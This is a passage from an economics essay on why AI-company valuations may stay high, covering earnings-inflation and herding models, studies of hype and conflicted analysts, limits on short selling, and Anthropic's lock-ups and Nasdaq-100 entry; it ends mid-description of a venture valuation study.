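Each year the founder inflates earnings by $30 million, but last year's inflation lowers them by $39 million, so reported earnings are $9 million lower than they would be without the practice. Investors know this and allow for it, so the share price is correct. But the founder would lose money by stopping. Without the usual $30 million, investors would think the business had weakened and would value it at $60 million less. The founder would lose $36 million and regain only $31.9 million from next year's higher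 earnings. Stein compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, because everyone would be better off without the inflation, but investors have no reason to believe a founder who promises to stop.

In this model, inflated results make the company worth $90 million less than it could be, but its price reflects that loss. The company would be overpriced only if investors did not expect the results to be inflated.

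Stein thought that start-ups would feel less of this pressure because their current earnings say little about the future. A money manager told him that analysts of high-tech start-ups joked that they didn't worry about current earnings until they turned positive. But investors in AI start-ups do extrapolate from revenue growth, so managers should feel the same pressure to raise run-rate revenue. They can do this by offering discounts in the month the company will measure, or by rushing a one-off contract. The pressure also rises when a company has little cash of its own and must keep selling shares, as many AI companies do.

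### Why fund managers copy one another

Promotion would matter less if professional investors acted on their own doubts. Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, explained that they may not, because a fund manager who is wrong alone looks worse than one who is wrong along with everybody else.

1. Two fund managers decide in turn whether to invest in a company, which is equally likely to succeed or fail.
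2. Each manager has an even chance of being skilled. Nobody knows who is skilled, including the managers.
3. Each manager privately judges the company. A skilled manager is right 80% of the time, and an unskilled one 50%. Two skilled managers always reach the same judgment because they understand the same evidence, so they also make the same mistakes.
4. Clients see who invested and what happened to the company, and then revise their opinion of each manager. The managers care only about that opinion.

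Suppose the first manager likes the company and invests, but the second thinks it is a bad bet. The table shows the probability clients would then assign to the second manager being skilled, if they took that manager's decision as an honest judgment.

| Second manager's decision | Company succeeds | Company fails |
|---|---|---|
| Invests as well | 65% | 46% |
| Stays out | 13% | 53% |

Two skilled managers never disagree, so disagreement suggests that at least one is unskilled. A manager who is right alone therefore gets less credit than one who is right along with others.

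The two private judgments cancel out, so the second manager thinks success and failure are equally likely. Investing gives an average reputation of 56%, and staying out gives 33%, so the second manager invests. Clients will eventually realize that second managers always copy, and will learn nothing from their decisions. The second manager's reputation then stays at 50%, which is still better than 33%. If success would earn clients $80 million and failure would lose them $100 million, the second manager has knowingly made an investment with an expected loss of $10 million.

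Scharfstein and Stein believed that managers would copy each other only if skilled managers tended to make the same mistakes. In a comment on the paper, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000) showed that this is true in the model only if the company's chances of success start out exactly even. If everyone initially thinks success is 60% likely and two managers then reach opposing judgments, the second still thinks it is 60% likely. That manager is therefore more likely to look right by investing, even if managers' mistakes are unrelated. Mild general optimism is enough to start the copying, and optimism about AI is widespread.

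In such an industry, the number of funds that own a company is weak evidence of how many people have judged it to be good, because fifty funds may have relied on the first one's opinion. *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets*, a research review by Bikhchandani and Sharma (2001), explains that pay can add to the effect, because a manager whose bonus depends on a comparison with rivals takes a risk by doing anything different. The model fits venture capital less well than ordinary funds. A venture fund that backs a great company when nobody else will can earn a fortune and a reputation, so the reward for being right alone is much larger there than the table suggests.

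### Whether investors see through promotion

One simple way to test whether investors discount hype is to look at a promotion that contains almost no information, such as a name change. In a 2001 paper, Michael Cooper, Orlin Dimitrov and Raghavendra Rau studied 95 companies that adopted internet-style names, such as ones ending in ".com", in 1998 and 1999. Over the ten days around the announcement, their shares gained about 74 percentage points more than normal. The gain was similar for companies that did little business on the internet, and it did not reverse in the following months.

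Rau describes a follow-up study of companies that removed ".com" from their names after the crash of 2000. Investors rewarded them with abnormal gains of about 64% over 60 days. Removing ".com" might have signaled that a company was leaving a losing business, but it's hard to find as sensible a reason why companies that were barely online had earlier gained from adding it. Investors rewarded a name change again in December 2017, when the drinks company Long Island Iced Tea renamed itself Long Blockchain and its shares nearly tripled in a day.

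Most of these companies were small, and professional investors may pay more attention to the source of a promotion. Underwriters' advice provides a test of this, because a bank's analysts publish recommendations on companies that the bank has just helped to list. *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations* (Michaely and Womack, 1999) reported that analysts who helped to win underwriting business could earn bonuses two to four times those of analysts who did not. In surveys, about 75% of executives who had taken their companies public said that the reputation of a bank's research department and its analyst was a key reason for choosing it.

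Michaely and Womack examined 391 American companies that listed in 1990 and 1991. For 25 days after a listing, the rules stopped underwriters from commenting on the company's value. In the month after that:

- Analysts at the lead underwriter issued 50% more "buy" recommendations than analysts at other brokers.
- The shares that underwriters recommended had been falling during the previous 30 days, while those that other brokers recommended had been rising. Underwriters seem to have stepped in when a share needed help.
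- A recommendation raised the price by 2.7% if it came from the underwriter and by 4.4% if it came from someone else.
- Over the two years from the listing, the underwriters' choices did worse than the other brokers' choices by more than 50 percentage points.

Michaely and Womack compared the same banks' recommendations of clients and non-clients, and for 12 of the 14 brokers, the recommendations of non-clients did better. We would expect the opposite if underwriters gave more accurate advice about their clients because they knew them better than anyone else.

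Investors reacted less to the underwriters' advice, so they were partly aware of the problem, but Michaely and Womack concluded that they did not discount it enough. The size of the shortfall is uncertain because the two-year comparison starts on the day of the listing and so includes price changes that came before the advice. In *Do Analysts' Conflicts Matter*, Agrawal and Chen (2008) used the revenue of analysts' employers to measure the strength of each conflict. They agreed that conflicted analysts were more optimistic, especially in the late 1990s. But prices responded to upgrades and downgrades as though investors had allowed for the conflict, and shares did no worse over the following year when the conflict was larger. *Conflict or Credibility* argues that conflicted research even helped markets, because it let a company signal good inside news that would have been legally risky to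 put in a prospectus.

In April 2003 ten large banks agreed to pay about $1.4 billion to settle charges over their stock research. According to the SEC's *Ten of Nation's Top Investment Firms Settle Enforcement Actions* (2003), this consisted of $487.5 million in penalties, $387.5 million in returned profits, $432.5 million for independent research and $80 million for investor education. The charges, which the banks neither admitted nor denied, included issuing fraudulent research reports at Credit Suisse First Boston, Merrill Lynch and Salomon Smith Barney. Jack Grubman, a telecoms analyst at Salomon, paid $15 million and accepted a lifetime ban from the industry. Henry Blodget, Merrill's internet analyst, paid $4 million. In private e-mails he had disparaged companies that Merrill was recommending to the public, which is the kind of evidence needed to distinguish hype from sincere optimism.

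The banks also had to separate research from investment banking. According to the SEC's fact sheet on the settlement, bankers could no longer evaluate analysts, influence their pay or take them to meetings to win business. On 5 December 2025 the SEC agreed to end the settlement's remaining obligations, and a court approved the change, according to FINRA, the brokerage industry's own regulator. A FINRA rule from 2015 still restricts paying analysts for deals and bars bankers from influencing what analysts cover. But the law firm Freshfields points out that the rule leaves each bank to design its own procedures, whereas the settlement prescribed them. SpaceX and Anthropic both listed within a year of the change.

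### The internet that doubled every 100 days

In the late 1990s many people believed that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, which would multiply it by about 12.5 each year. Using measurements he had made with Kerry Coffman at AT&T's research laboratories, Odlyzko found in *Internet growth* that traffic on the main American networks had about doubled each year since 1997. A company that expanded its network to match two years of the claimed growth would have ended up with about 39 times the capacity it needed.

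Anyone could have used simple arithmetic to check the claim that internet traffic was doubling every three months. At the end of 1994 the main American network carried about 15 terabytes a month. If traffic had then doubled every three months, it would have grown about 17 million times by the end of 2000. That would have been 1.5 megabits a second, day and night, for each of 500 million users. Most people at the time had modems that could handle at most 28 kilobits a second, and used them for less than an hour a day.

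The claim that internet traffic doubled every three or four months was true for a while in 1995 and 1996. After that, executives at UUNET, one of the largest network operators, mostly talked about the capacity of their own network, which was growing faster than the rest. Odlyzko (2010) explained in an e-mail to network engineers that the press and public took them to mean traffic on the whole internet. He found a transcript in which an industry expert asks a UUNET executive about traffic, the executive answers about capacity, and neither man notices. In another message, he noted that the US Department of Commerce repeated the claim about traffic in an official paper in April 1998 and attributed it to UUNET.

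Misunderstanding doesn't fully explain the exaggerated claims about internet traffic. In March 2000 the chairman of the London Internet Exchange said that its traffic doubled about every hundred days, although the exchange's own statistics showed that it had taken more than 200 days to double. That year the head of Level 3, which was laying fiber-optic cable, cited traffic doubling every three or four months as proof that supply could not meet demand. Odlyzko thought the claim had helped inflate the share prices of companies selling optical equipment.

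The error lasted because internet providers kept their accurate figures private, and better data took five years to emerge, according to the internet research group CAIDA. AI companies now publicize how many gigawatts of data centers they plan and how many tokens (pieces of text) their models process. Both figures can grow quickly without customers paying more.

### False claims about AI

"AI washing" means making false or exaggerated claims about a company's use of AI. The SEC brought its first such cases in March 2024 against two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions. Delphia paid a $225,000 penalty for falsely telling clients that its AI used their spending and social media data to choose investments.

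Nate, a shopping app, raised more than $40 million after its founder, Albert Saniger, told investors that AI completed customers' purchases. American prosecutors alleged in April 2025 that the real rate of automation was effectively zero and that workers, mostly in the Philippines, completed the purchases by hand. Little of this was new to investors, because the news site The Information had reported on Nate's use of manual labor in 2022 and the company had run out of money by January 2023.

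In 2019 the Wall Street Journal reported that Builder.ai, a British start-up then called Engineer.ai that promised to build apps with the help of AI, had exaggerated its use of the technology. Investors including Microsoft and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund still invested afterward, and the company raised about $450 million in all. It became insolvent in May 2025, after cutting its estimate of 2024 revenue from $220 million to about $55 million. The report that it had exaggerated its use of AI had been public for almost six years, but the inflated revenue stayed hidden until the final months.

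Some frauds mention AI only to attract investors. In 2026 the SEC sued over a crypto trading platform that allegedly took $12.5 million from more than 300 investors, using AI trading signals that never existed. Romero (2026), in *Fake signals, frozen accounts*, reported that the organizers had impersonated advisers at real financial companies. This is ordinary fraud and not evidence about the value of companies that build AI.

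The SEC is now examining larger companies as well. David Woodcock, its head of enforcement, told Reuters in October that the agency was reviewing what AI companies tell investors, according to EconoTimes' *SEC Enforcement Chief Says AI Disclosures Could Trigger Action* (2026). PYMNTS's *SEC’s AI Disclosure Scrutiny Meets Growing Unease Over Infrastructure Financing* (2026) reported that the review comes amid concern about infrastructure spending and circular financing. But the agency's enforcement actions overall fell again, to 348 in the year to September 2026, though its leaders say they don't measure success by the number of cases, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026).

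Courts do little to restrain hype, because most of these prosecutions concern plainly false statements about the present. Since 1995 American law has protected listed companies from most private lawsuits over forecasts that carry meaningful warnings. This protection does not cover initial public offerings, so a company like Anthropic has a reason to be more careful in its prospectus than in its executives' interviews a year later.

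### Bold forecasts that came true

Some bold revenue forecasts for AI companies have proved too low. In May 2023 Nvidia forecast revenue of $11 billion for the next quarter, when analysts expected about $7 billion. Actual revenue was $13.5 billion, and Nvidia's quarterly revenue is now more than ten times the forecast. In October 2025 Reuters reported that Anthropic was aiming for annualized revenue of $20 billion to $26 billion by the end of 2026. It had reached about $81 billion by the end of October 2026. An investor who assumed the target was hype and halved it would have underestimated revenue by a factor of six to eight.

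People with nothing to sell have also underestimated AI. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasters to predict how well AI models would do on a set of competition mathematics problems. The forecasters expected the best model to solve 12.7% of the problems by June 2022, but it solved 50.3%. At that time, a founder who sounded wildly optimistic about AI could have been closer to the truth than a neutral expert.

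These successes are good evidence that AI executives' optimism has often been justified, but weaker evidence about the forecasts that support today's valuations, because short-term and long-term forecasts come with different incentives. Nvidia's managers knew that investors would check their figure within three months, which gave them a reason to choose a number the company could beat. A forecast of revenue in the 2030s helps to sell shares now, and the people who made it may have sold theirs before anyone can check it.

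## Why sceptical investors do not force prices down

An investor who disbelieves a company's forecasts can sell its shares, or sell short by borrowing shares, selling them and buying them back later. Selling short at $100 and buying back at $50 earns $50, less the fee for borrowing. Economists call trading against a mispricing "arbitrage". If enough informed investors did it, an overpriced company's shares would soon fall to their fundamental value. In practice, sceptics may be unable to sell short, may run out of money, or may find it more profitable to wait.

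### When only optimists can trade

In 1977 Edward Miller pointed out that when short selling is hard, the most optimistic investors set a share's price, because sceptics who own no shares can only decline to buy.

Suppose a share is worth $100, and 1,000 investors have estimates of its value spread evenly between $50 and $150. They are right on average, and each can afford one share. If the company has 300 shares, the 300 most optimistic investors will own them. Their estimates are all above $120, so the price is $120. If sceptics could borrow and sell another 200 shares, the market would need 500 buyers, and the price would fall to $100.

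Wider disagreement raises the price in this example. If the estimates ranged from $0 to $200, the average would still be $100, but the 300 keenest buyers would pay $140. Having fewer shares to trade also raises the price, which would be $140 with the original estimates and only 100 shares. Investors disagree a great deal about AI companies, and the newly listed ones have few shares to trade.

Miller's argument assumes rather naive buyers. Anyone who knows that sceptics cannot sell should realize that the price leaves out their opinions and lower their own estimate, just as a careful investor marks down a company that stays silent. If all buyers did this correctly, prices would be right on average despite the limits on short selling. Bad news would still reach prices more slowly than good news, because some of the people who knew the bad news could not trade on it.

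### When sceptics run out of money

Selling short takes capital, and the investors who know enough to do it mostly manage other people's money. *The Limits of Arbitrage* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) shows that this can stop them from short selling when prices are most wrong.

Suppose a fund manager has $100 million from clients and believes, correctly, that a share priced at $100 is worth $50. The fund sells a million shares short. Its broker holds the money from the sale as security and requires the fund's own money to stay above 30% of the cost of buying the shares back.

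1. The price rises to $150. The fund has lost $50 million and has $50 million left. The broker requires $45 million, so the fund can hold on.
2. At $154 the fund has $46 million left and needs slightly more than that. The broker asks for more money.
3. At $180 the fund has $20 million left and needs $54 million. If it has found no new money, it must buy back the shares, which pushes the price up further.
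4. The price falls to $50. The fund would have made $50 million if it had been able to wait, but it has lost $80 million.

A cautious manager would bet less. If the fund had sold only 500,000 shares short, it would have $60 million left at $180, and the broker would require only $27 million. But its clients would have lost 40% while other investors were getting rich, and if they withdrew more than $33 million, the fund would again have to close the bet. Withdrawing would be reasonable, because they do not understand the trade and so cannot tell an unlucky manager from an incompetent one. Yet the bet would have become more profitable, since each share sold short at $180 would eventually earn $130, compared with $50 for a share sold at $100.

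Shleifer and Vishny's model concerns an asset that pessimists have underpriced, but the same logic applies to overpriced assets. Suppose the asset is worth $100 million. Pessimists push its price down by $20 million, and informed funds invest all their $10 million, which brings the price back up to $90 million. The pessimism then doubles, to $40 million. If clients withdraw nothing, the funds' holding loses value as the price falls, and the price settles at $67.5 million. If clients instead withdraw $2 for every $1 the funds lose, the funds end up with nothing and the price falls to $60 million, the same as it would be without them. Buying at that price would return 67% once the price recovered to $100 million, but the funds can no longer buy.

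Managers can foresee such withdrawals, so they bet less from the start. In the model, clients judge a manager only by recent returns. Managers who invest their own money, or whose clients have agreed not to withdraw for years, can wait much longer.

### When sceptics prefer to wait

*Bubbles and Crashes* (Abreu and Brunnermeier, 2003) models sceptics who together have enough money to end a bubble but choose not to. The price of a share passes its fundamental value and keeps rising. Sceptics notice this one after another, and none of them knows whether they noticed before or after the others. The price collapses once enough of them have sold. Those who sell too soon miss the rest of the rise, and those who sell too late take the whole loss.

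A sceptic therefore compares the gain from holding a little longer with the risk of a crash. Suppose a $100 share is rising 20 percentage points a year faster than cash in the bank would grow, and half of its price is bubble. Holding it for another month earns about $1.67 more than cash, while a crash would cost $50. Holding pays if the chance of a crash that month is below 1.67/50, or 3.3%, which is a rate of 40% a year. In general, a sceptic keeps holding while

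yearly rate of crashes < (excess growth rate) / (bubble's share of the price)

| Bubble's share of the price | Price paid for $1 of fundamental value | Loss in a crash on a $100 share | Sceptics hold while the crash rate is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $1.25 | $20 | 100% a year |
| 50% | $2.00 | $50 | 40% a year |
| 80% | $5.00 | $80 | 25% a year |

If crashes occur at a steady rate of 25% a year, the chance of one within a year is about 22%. So even an investor who knows that a share costs five times what it is worth should keep holding it if the chance of a crash in the coming year is below about 22%.

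The rule also determines how long the bubble lasts. Suppose it takes two years from when the price first exceeds fundamental value for enough sceptics to notice that their selling could end the bubble. A sceptic who is about to sell may be the first of that group or the last, so the crash may come at any time in the next two years, which is initially a rate of 50% a year. With excess growth of 20% a year, selling is worthwhile once the bubble is 40% of the price, because a 50% annual risk of losing 40% offsets the 20% gain. That takes just over two and a half years, so each sceptic waits six or seven months after noticing the bubble before selling. If they had all sold as soon as they noticed, the bubble would have burst after two years, at 33% of the price. If it took five years for enough sceptics to notice, the crash rate would start at only 20% a year. Their selling would then never end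 the bubble, which would last until something else ended it.

Fund managers have another reason to hold, because they may lose clients if they stay out of the boom. If those clients are worth 5% of the fund a year, the limit for a 50% bubble rises from 40% to 50% a year. Abreu and Brunnermeier describe two managers who took opposite sides in the dot-com boom and both failed. Julian Robertson refused to buy technology shares for his Tiger fund, which closed because its returns could not keep up with those of dot-com shares. Stanley Druckenmiller, who ran George Soros's Quantum Fund, knew that the shares were overvalued but held them because he expected the boom to last a little longer. He resigned after heavy losses in April 2000.

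Sceptics cannot agree on a date to sell, but anything they all see at the same time can lead them to sell together. A news item may therefore cause a much larger fall in prices than its content justifies.

The model's main weakness is its assumption that sceptics' selling does not affect the price before the crash. Enthusiasts buy every share that sceptics sell until they can buy no more. In real markets, early selling slows a rise, which other investors can take as a sign to sell. Abreu and Brunnermeier relax the assumption somewhat by allowing smaller price drops before the final crash, and they expect a fuller model to give similar results.

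### What sceptics did in the dot-com boom

In a 2004 study, Markus Brunnermeier and Stefan Nagel tested whether well-informed investors bet against bubbles or ride them, using the holdings that 53 hedge fund managers reported to the SEC between 1998 and 2000. Near the peak of the technology bubble, these managers had nearly a third of their share portfolios in expensive technology companies, which made up only about a fifth of the market. They also tended to sell each company's shares before the price fell, so they avoided much of the crash. The filings don't list shares sold short, but the funds' returns also rose and fell with technology shares, so short positions had not offset the exposure.

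These findings fit Abreu and Brunnermeier's model better than Miller's, because the funds owned the shares and could have sold them at any time, unlike sceptics whom the rules shut out. The timing of their sales is the key evidence, since managers who simply believed in the internet would also have held technology shares but would have had no particular reason to sell before prices fell.

The clearest evidence that sceptics sometimes can't act comes from 3Com, a maker of networking equipment. On 2 March 2000 it sold about 5% of its handheld computer subsidiary, Palm, to the public. It planned to give the rest to its own shareholders later that year, at about 1.5 Palm shares for each 3Com share. Owen Lamont and Richard Thaler described what followed in a 2003 paper.

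At the end of the first day a Palm share cost $95.06. Each 3Com share carried a right to about $145 of Palm shares but cost only $81.81. Investors were therefore valuing the rest of 3Com at about minus $63 a share, although it was profitable and held about $10 a share in cash and securities. A trader could in principle have bought 100 3Com shares for $8,181 and sold 152 borrowed Palm shares for $14,449. After 3Com handed out its Palm shares, the trader could have used them to repay the loan, keeping $6,268 and 100 shares in what remained of 3Com.

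Few traders could do this, because hardly any Palm shares were available to borrow. Those who found some paid fees of up to 35% a year. The gap took about two months to close. Unlike most claims of overpricing, this one doesn't depend on an estimate of what Palm was worth. Lamont and Thaler found five similar cases, all small issues by technology companies. These cases show that a blatant mispricing can last for months when few shares are available to borrow, but not that the same happens when shares are easy to borrow.

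Eli Ofek and Matthew Richardson applied Miller's argument to the whole sector. Their 2003 paper covered about 400 internet companies, most of them recently listed. After a listing, a lock-up stops insiders from selling, typically for 180 days, so only the minority of shares sold to the public can trade. Ofek and Richardson found that internet shares cost more to borrow than other shares and that short sellers had borrowed more of them. As lock-ups ended between November 1999 and April 2000, the value of the internet shares that insiders were free to sell rose from about $70 billion to more than $270 billion, and prices began to collapse toward the end of that period.

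The timing fits Miller's theory, but many other things happened that spring, including interest rate rises. Investors also know in advance when each lock-up ends, so sensible buyers should allow for it. In a 2001 study of 1,948 lock-ups, Laura Field and Gordon Hanka found that shares fell about 1.5% more than normal around the expiry, while trading volume rose permanently by 40%. A fall of 1.5% is too small to explain a sector's crash, though hundreds of lock-ups ending within a few months may have a larger effect than one ending alone.

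### Evidence against the role of short-sale limits

If Miller is right, the shares that investors disagree about most should be the most overpriced and do badly afterward. *Divergence of Opinion and Equity Returns* (Doukas, Kim and Pantzalis, 2006) found the reverse. It measured disagreement by the spread of analysts' forecasts, after removing the part that reflects uncertainty shared by all analysts. Shares with more disagreement earned higher returns, as we would expect if investors treat disagreement as a risk and demand a reward for it.

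In 2006, Robert Battalio and Paul Schultz challenged the claim that limits on short selling had kept internet shares overpriced. An investor who can't borrow a share can imitate a short sale by buying an option to sell the share at a set price and selling an option to buy it at the same price. If limits on short selling had kept internet shares too high, the share prices implied by these options would have been well below the market prices. Using trades from the peak of the boom, Battalio and Schultz found almost no gap, and concluded that ordinary investors could have bet against the shares cheaply. Palm was an exception. So most sceptics had a way to bet against internet shares in early 2000, but chose not to or could not afford to.

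The most convincing test is an experiment by Steven Kaplan, Tobias Moskowitz and Berk Sensoy, published in 2013. They worked with a large money manager that owned many shares with high borrowing fees, and chose at random which of those shares it would lend. It lent out more than $580 million of shares in September 2008 and more than $250 million in the summer of 2009. Fees fell and short sellers borrowed more, but prices did not fall. The random choice rules out most other explanations for this result. However, the first phase lasted two weeks and the second four months, and both took place during or just after a financial crisis, when few shares were in a boom.

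Brav, Heaton and Li (2010), in *The limits of the limits of arbitrage*, used a broader measure of the risk that sceptics face. They looked at how much a share's price moves for reasons specific to that share, which a fund cannot protect itself against by trading other shares. They found strong support for the idea that this risk lets overpricing last, but none for the idea that it lets underpricing last. Someone who thinks a share is cheap can buy it with their own money and wait, while a short seller's losses grow as the price rises and the lender can ask for the share back.

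Together these studies weaken Miller's explanation more than they weaken the other two explanations. Short-sale limits may still matter a great deal in a few companies with hardly any shares to trade, and some AI companies now fit that description.

### Free float and lock-ups at Anthropic

Parekh reported that Anthropic raised more than $81 billion in its public offering. At a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, that is just over 5% of the company, almost the same proportion as in Palm's offering. Insiders and earlier investors own most of the rest. Under Miller's argument, the most enthusiastic buyers would set the price when the free float is this small, and the price should fall as more shares become available.

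Lock-ups at Anthropic end in stages over a year. The first ends on 15 December, when holders may sell as many as 303 million securities, according to EconoTimes' *ANT Climbs as MSCI's Dec. 1 Anthropic Addition Approaches* (2026). The public offering was for nearly 1 billion shares, so these sales could increase the free float by almost a third. Short sellers increased their bets as the date approached, according to Investing.com's *Anthropic short interest climbs as IPO lockup expiry nears*.

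But unlike Palm, Anthropic is easy for sceptics to bet against. Three days after its shares began trading, the fund company Leverage Shares by Themes published *How to Short Anthropic (ANT)* (2026). The guide covers short selling, put options (rights to sell at a fixed price) and "inverse" funds, which aim to rise when the share falls.

An inverse fund usually aims to move opposite to a share each day, which makes it a bad tool for betting on a slow correction. Suppose a share rises 25% one day, from $100 to $125, and falls 20% the next, back to $100. An inverse fund that starts at $100 falls 25% to $75 and then rises 20% to $90, so its owner loses 10% even though the share is back at its starting price. The more the share's price swings before it corrects, the more a sceptic holding the fund loses.

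Anthropic's share price fell below the $83 offer price to $81.91 on 24 November, then closed at $121.04 on 3 December. Someone who sold short at the low would have been down 48% in nine days. In the earlier example, the broker asked the $100 million fund for more money after a 54% rise.

### Forced buying by index funds

An index fund holds the companies in a list, such as the Nasdaq-100, in proportion to their size. When a company joins the list, the fund must buy its shares whatever the price, so index funds can prop up an excessive price. In Miller's example, if index funds bought 50 of the 300 shares, only 250 would be left for everyone else and the price would rise from $120 to $125. However, index funds also make short selling easier, because they hold shares for a long time and often lend them out for a fee.

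Nasdaq used to make large new listings wait three months to join the Nasdaq-100. According to Parekh, it cut the wait to 15 trading days and dropped the minimum free float in 2026, when it was competing for SpaceX's listing. SpaceX reportedly made early entry a condition of choosing Nasdaq over the New York Stock Exchange. It listed on 12 June and joined the index on 7 July, which led to about $8.5 billion of purchases. Anthropic will join on 21 December.

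Estimates of how much index funds will have to buy differ widely. JPMorgan expects more than $12 billion. Inquisitr's *Anthropic to join Nasdaq-100, with roughly $6 billion in fund buying expected* (2026) relayed market estimates of about $6 billion, with $4.5 billion coming from a single fund. Bloomberg Intelligence estimated $4.6 billion, according to Faisal's *Anthropic Joins the Nasdaq-100* (2026). At the closing price on 3 December, these sums would buy between 4% and 10% of the shares from the public offering. The securities that come out of lock-up six days earlier would be worth up to $37 billion at that price. If holders sold a third of them, they would supply as many shares as even JPMorgan expects index funds to buy.

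Anthropic's shares rose 8% on the day Nasdaq announced the company's entry, adding about $160 billion to its valuation, more than 13 times JPMorgan's estimate. The shares were already rebounding from their November low, so forced buying can explain only part of the rise. But just over 5% of the company's shares trade, and their price sets the valuation of the whole company.

Other index providers have been more careful. Liverance (2026) explained in *Your Index Funds Will Soon Be Forced to Buy This $1.4 Trillion Company* that S&P Dow Jones kept its rule that a company must trade for 12 months before it can join the S&P 500, and that the company must also have made a profit over four quarters. Funds that track the whole American market, however, buy a listing as large as Anthropic's after its fifth trading day. In Liverance's example, a retired engineer with $1.2 million in index funds would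 end up with about $985 of Anthropic shares, compared with about $2,500 that he already held indirectly through Amazon, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft.

Forced buying did not keep SpaceX's price up for long. Liverance calculated that $10,000 invested in its shares on the day it joined the Nasdaq-100 was worth $9,573 four months later. This is only one company, and AI shares in general fell that autumn, but it suggests that index buying raises a price once rather than giving it lasting support. Part of the ECB's November review, Scommegna's *Financial stability risks from large IPOs, equity issuance and passive investing* (2026), covers the subject. In 2024 the ECB had already warned that passive investing, despite its clear benefits for individual savers, might make the financial system less stable.

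### How short sellers of AI companies have fared

Michael Burry, whose criticism of the hyperscalers' depreciation drew a reply from Nvidia, has faced the problem Shleifer and Vishny describe. When he bet against American mortgages before 2008, his clients lost patience and tried to withdraw their money while the bet was still losing. He refused to let them, and the bet eventually made a very large profit.

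His bets against AI have gone less smoothly. In the autumn of 2023 his firm, Scion, reported put options against a fund of chip companies. Three months later its filings no longer listed the options, and chip shares had risen by about a fifth. In November 2025 Scion reported put options on 1 million shares of Nvidia and 5 million shares of Palantir, a data analysis company. The press valued the Palantir bet at $912 million, which was the price of the shares the options covered. Burry said he had paid $9.2 million for the right to sell those shares at $50 each in 2027.

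Put options protect a sceptic if the share first rises to $180, because the buyer can lose no more than the price paid. But options expire, so a sceptic who is right about the company but a year early loses all of that money. Palantir's shares had closed at about $182 on 30 September 2025, the date the filing described, so Burry's options would be worth nothing in 2027 unless the price had fallen by more than 70% by then. The same month, Burry closed his fund to outside investors and told them that his view of what shares were worth had long been out of step with the market.

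Results for other sceptics depend almost entirely on timing. Anyone who sold $1 million of Nvidia shares short in January 2023 and managed to hold the position until November 2024 lost about $7 million. Someone who sold $1 million of CoreWeave shares short at the start of October 2026 made more than $400,000 that month, without necessarily understanding the industry any better.

### From Nvidia to private companies

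If Nvidia's price is too high, limits on short selling can't explain it, because few shares are easier to sell short. Almost all Nvidia shares are free to trade, and the large pension and index funds that hold them are willing to lend them for a small fee. Gene D'Avolio studied one large lender's loans in 2000 and 2001 and found that 91% of the shares on loan cost less than 1% a year to borrow. Borrowing $1 million of shares for a year costs $3,000 at a fee of 0.3%, but would have cost $350,000 at Palm's highest fee of 35%.

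Short sellers can lose heavily even when shares are cheap to borrow. Suppose sceptics had to short 2% of a $4.5 trillion company, or $90 billion, to move its price. If the price then rose by half, they would lose $45 billion before they were proved right. So if Nvidia is overpriced, it more likely stays that way for the reasons that Shleifer and Vishny or Abreu and Brunnermeier describe.

Shares in private companies are harder to sell short. To short OpenAI, a sceptic would need a shareholder willing to lend shares and usually the company's permission to transfer them. The broker would have no daily price for deciding how much collateral to demand, and the sceptic would have no public market in which to buy the shares back.

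Sceptics can bet against a listed investor instead, such as SoftBank in OpenAI's case, but that bet is imprecise. If OpenAI made up a third of such an investor's value and then lost half its own value, the investor's shares should fall by about 17%, and good news about its other holdings could easily hide that. Otherwise, a sceptic about a private company can do little more than decline to invest. The company then sells its new shares to whoever values them most, as in Miller's example, and nobody can sell against them.

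## Why private company valuations change rarely

A private company gets a new price only when it sells shares, and its managers have a lot of control over when that happens. A price that is too high can therefore last until the company next needs money.

### How a funding round sets a price

Start-ups raise money in funding rounds, typically every 12 to 24 months. One or two lead investors agree a price for new shares with the company, and the other investors accept it. The post-money valuation, which includes the money just raised, is that price multiplied by the total number of shares. In May 2026 Anthropic raised $65 billion at a post-money valuation of $965 billion (Anthropic, 2026). The new investors got 6.7% of the company at a price that valued it at $900 billion before their investment.

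The company usually announces the valuation itself, or reporters learn it from investors. Data firms then collect these figures, but their databases can disagree. After an investment group put $200 million into Uber in January 2016, one database listed the company's valuation as $7 billion, another as $14 billion and a third as $66.6 billion.

No one has to trade a private company's shares between funding rounds, and shareholders usually need the company's permission to sell. The last price therefore stays in databases, news stories and many funds' accounts until the next round. When a large shareholder of a listed company sells in a hurry, by contrast, the price falls that day and everyone can see it.

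### Why the headline figure can be too high

The post-money formula values every share at the price of the newest one. This works for most listed companies, which have one main kind of share. But start-up investors usually buy preferred shares, which carry rights that the common shares of founders and employees lack. The most common right lets investors get their money back before common shareholders receive anything if the company is sold or closes. They can instead take a proportional share of the proceeds if that would be worth more.

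Suppose a company is equally likely to sell eventually for $40 billion, $4 billion or nothing. New investors pay $2 billion for 10% of it, with the right to get their money back before other shareholders are paid.

| Sale price | New investors receive | Everyone else receives |
|---|---|---|
| $40 billion | $4 billion | $36 billion |
| $4 billion | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
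| Average | $2 billion | $12.7 billion |

The new investors receive $2 billion on average, which is what they paid, so their price is fair (ignoring discounting). Since they paid $2 billion for 10% of the company, the headline valuation is $20 billion. But the company's expected value is only $14.7 billion, so the headline valuation is 36% too high. The other shares are worth $12.7 billion, but would be valued at $18 billion at the newest price.

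Nobody has overpaid in this example. But it is a mistake to read $20 billion as the value of the whole company, and that mistake costs money when someone buys common shares at the newest price or accepts them as pay.

Gornall and Strebulaev (2020), in *Squaring venture capital valuations with reality*, measured this effect at 135 American "unicorns", private companies with reported valuations above $1 billion. Their method had four steps:

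1. Lawyers and law students read each company's certificate of incorporation, a legal filing that sets out the rights of each class of shares. The average company had eight classes.
2. The researchers assumed that the company's value would move at random, with a volatility of 90% a year, until it was sold, listed or closed. On average this took four years.
3. For each possible final value, they worked out what each class would receive if its owners always chose the better option.
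4. They then searched for the value today at which the newest shares were worth exactly what investors had paid for them. They took this as the company's fair value.

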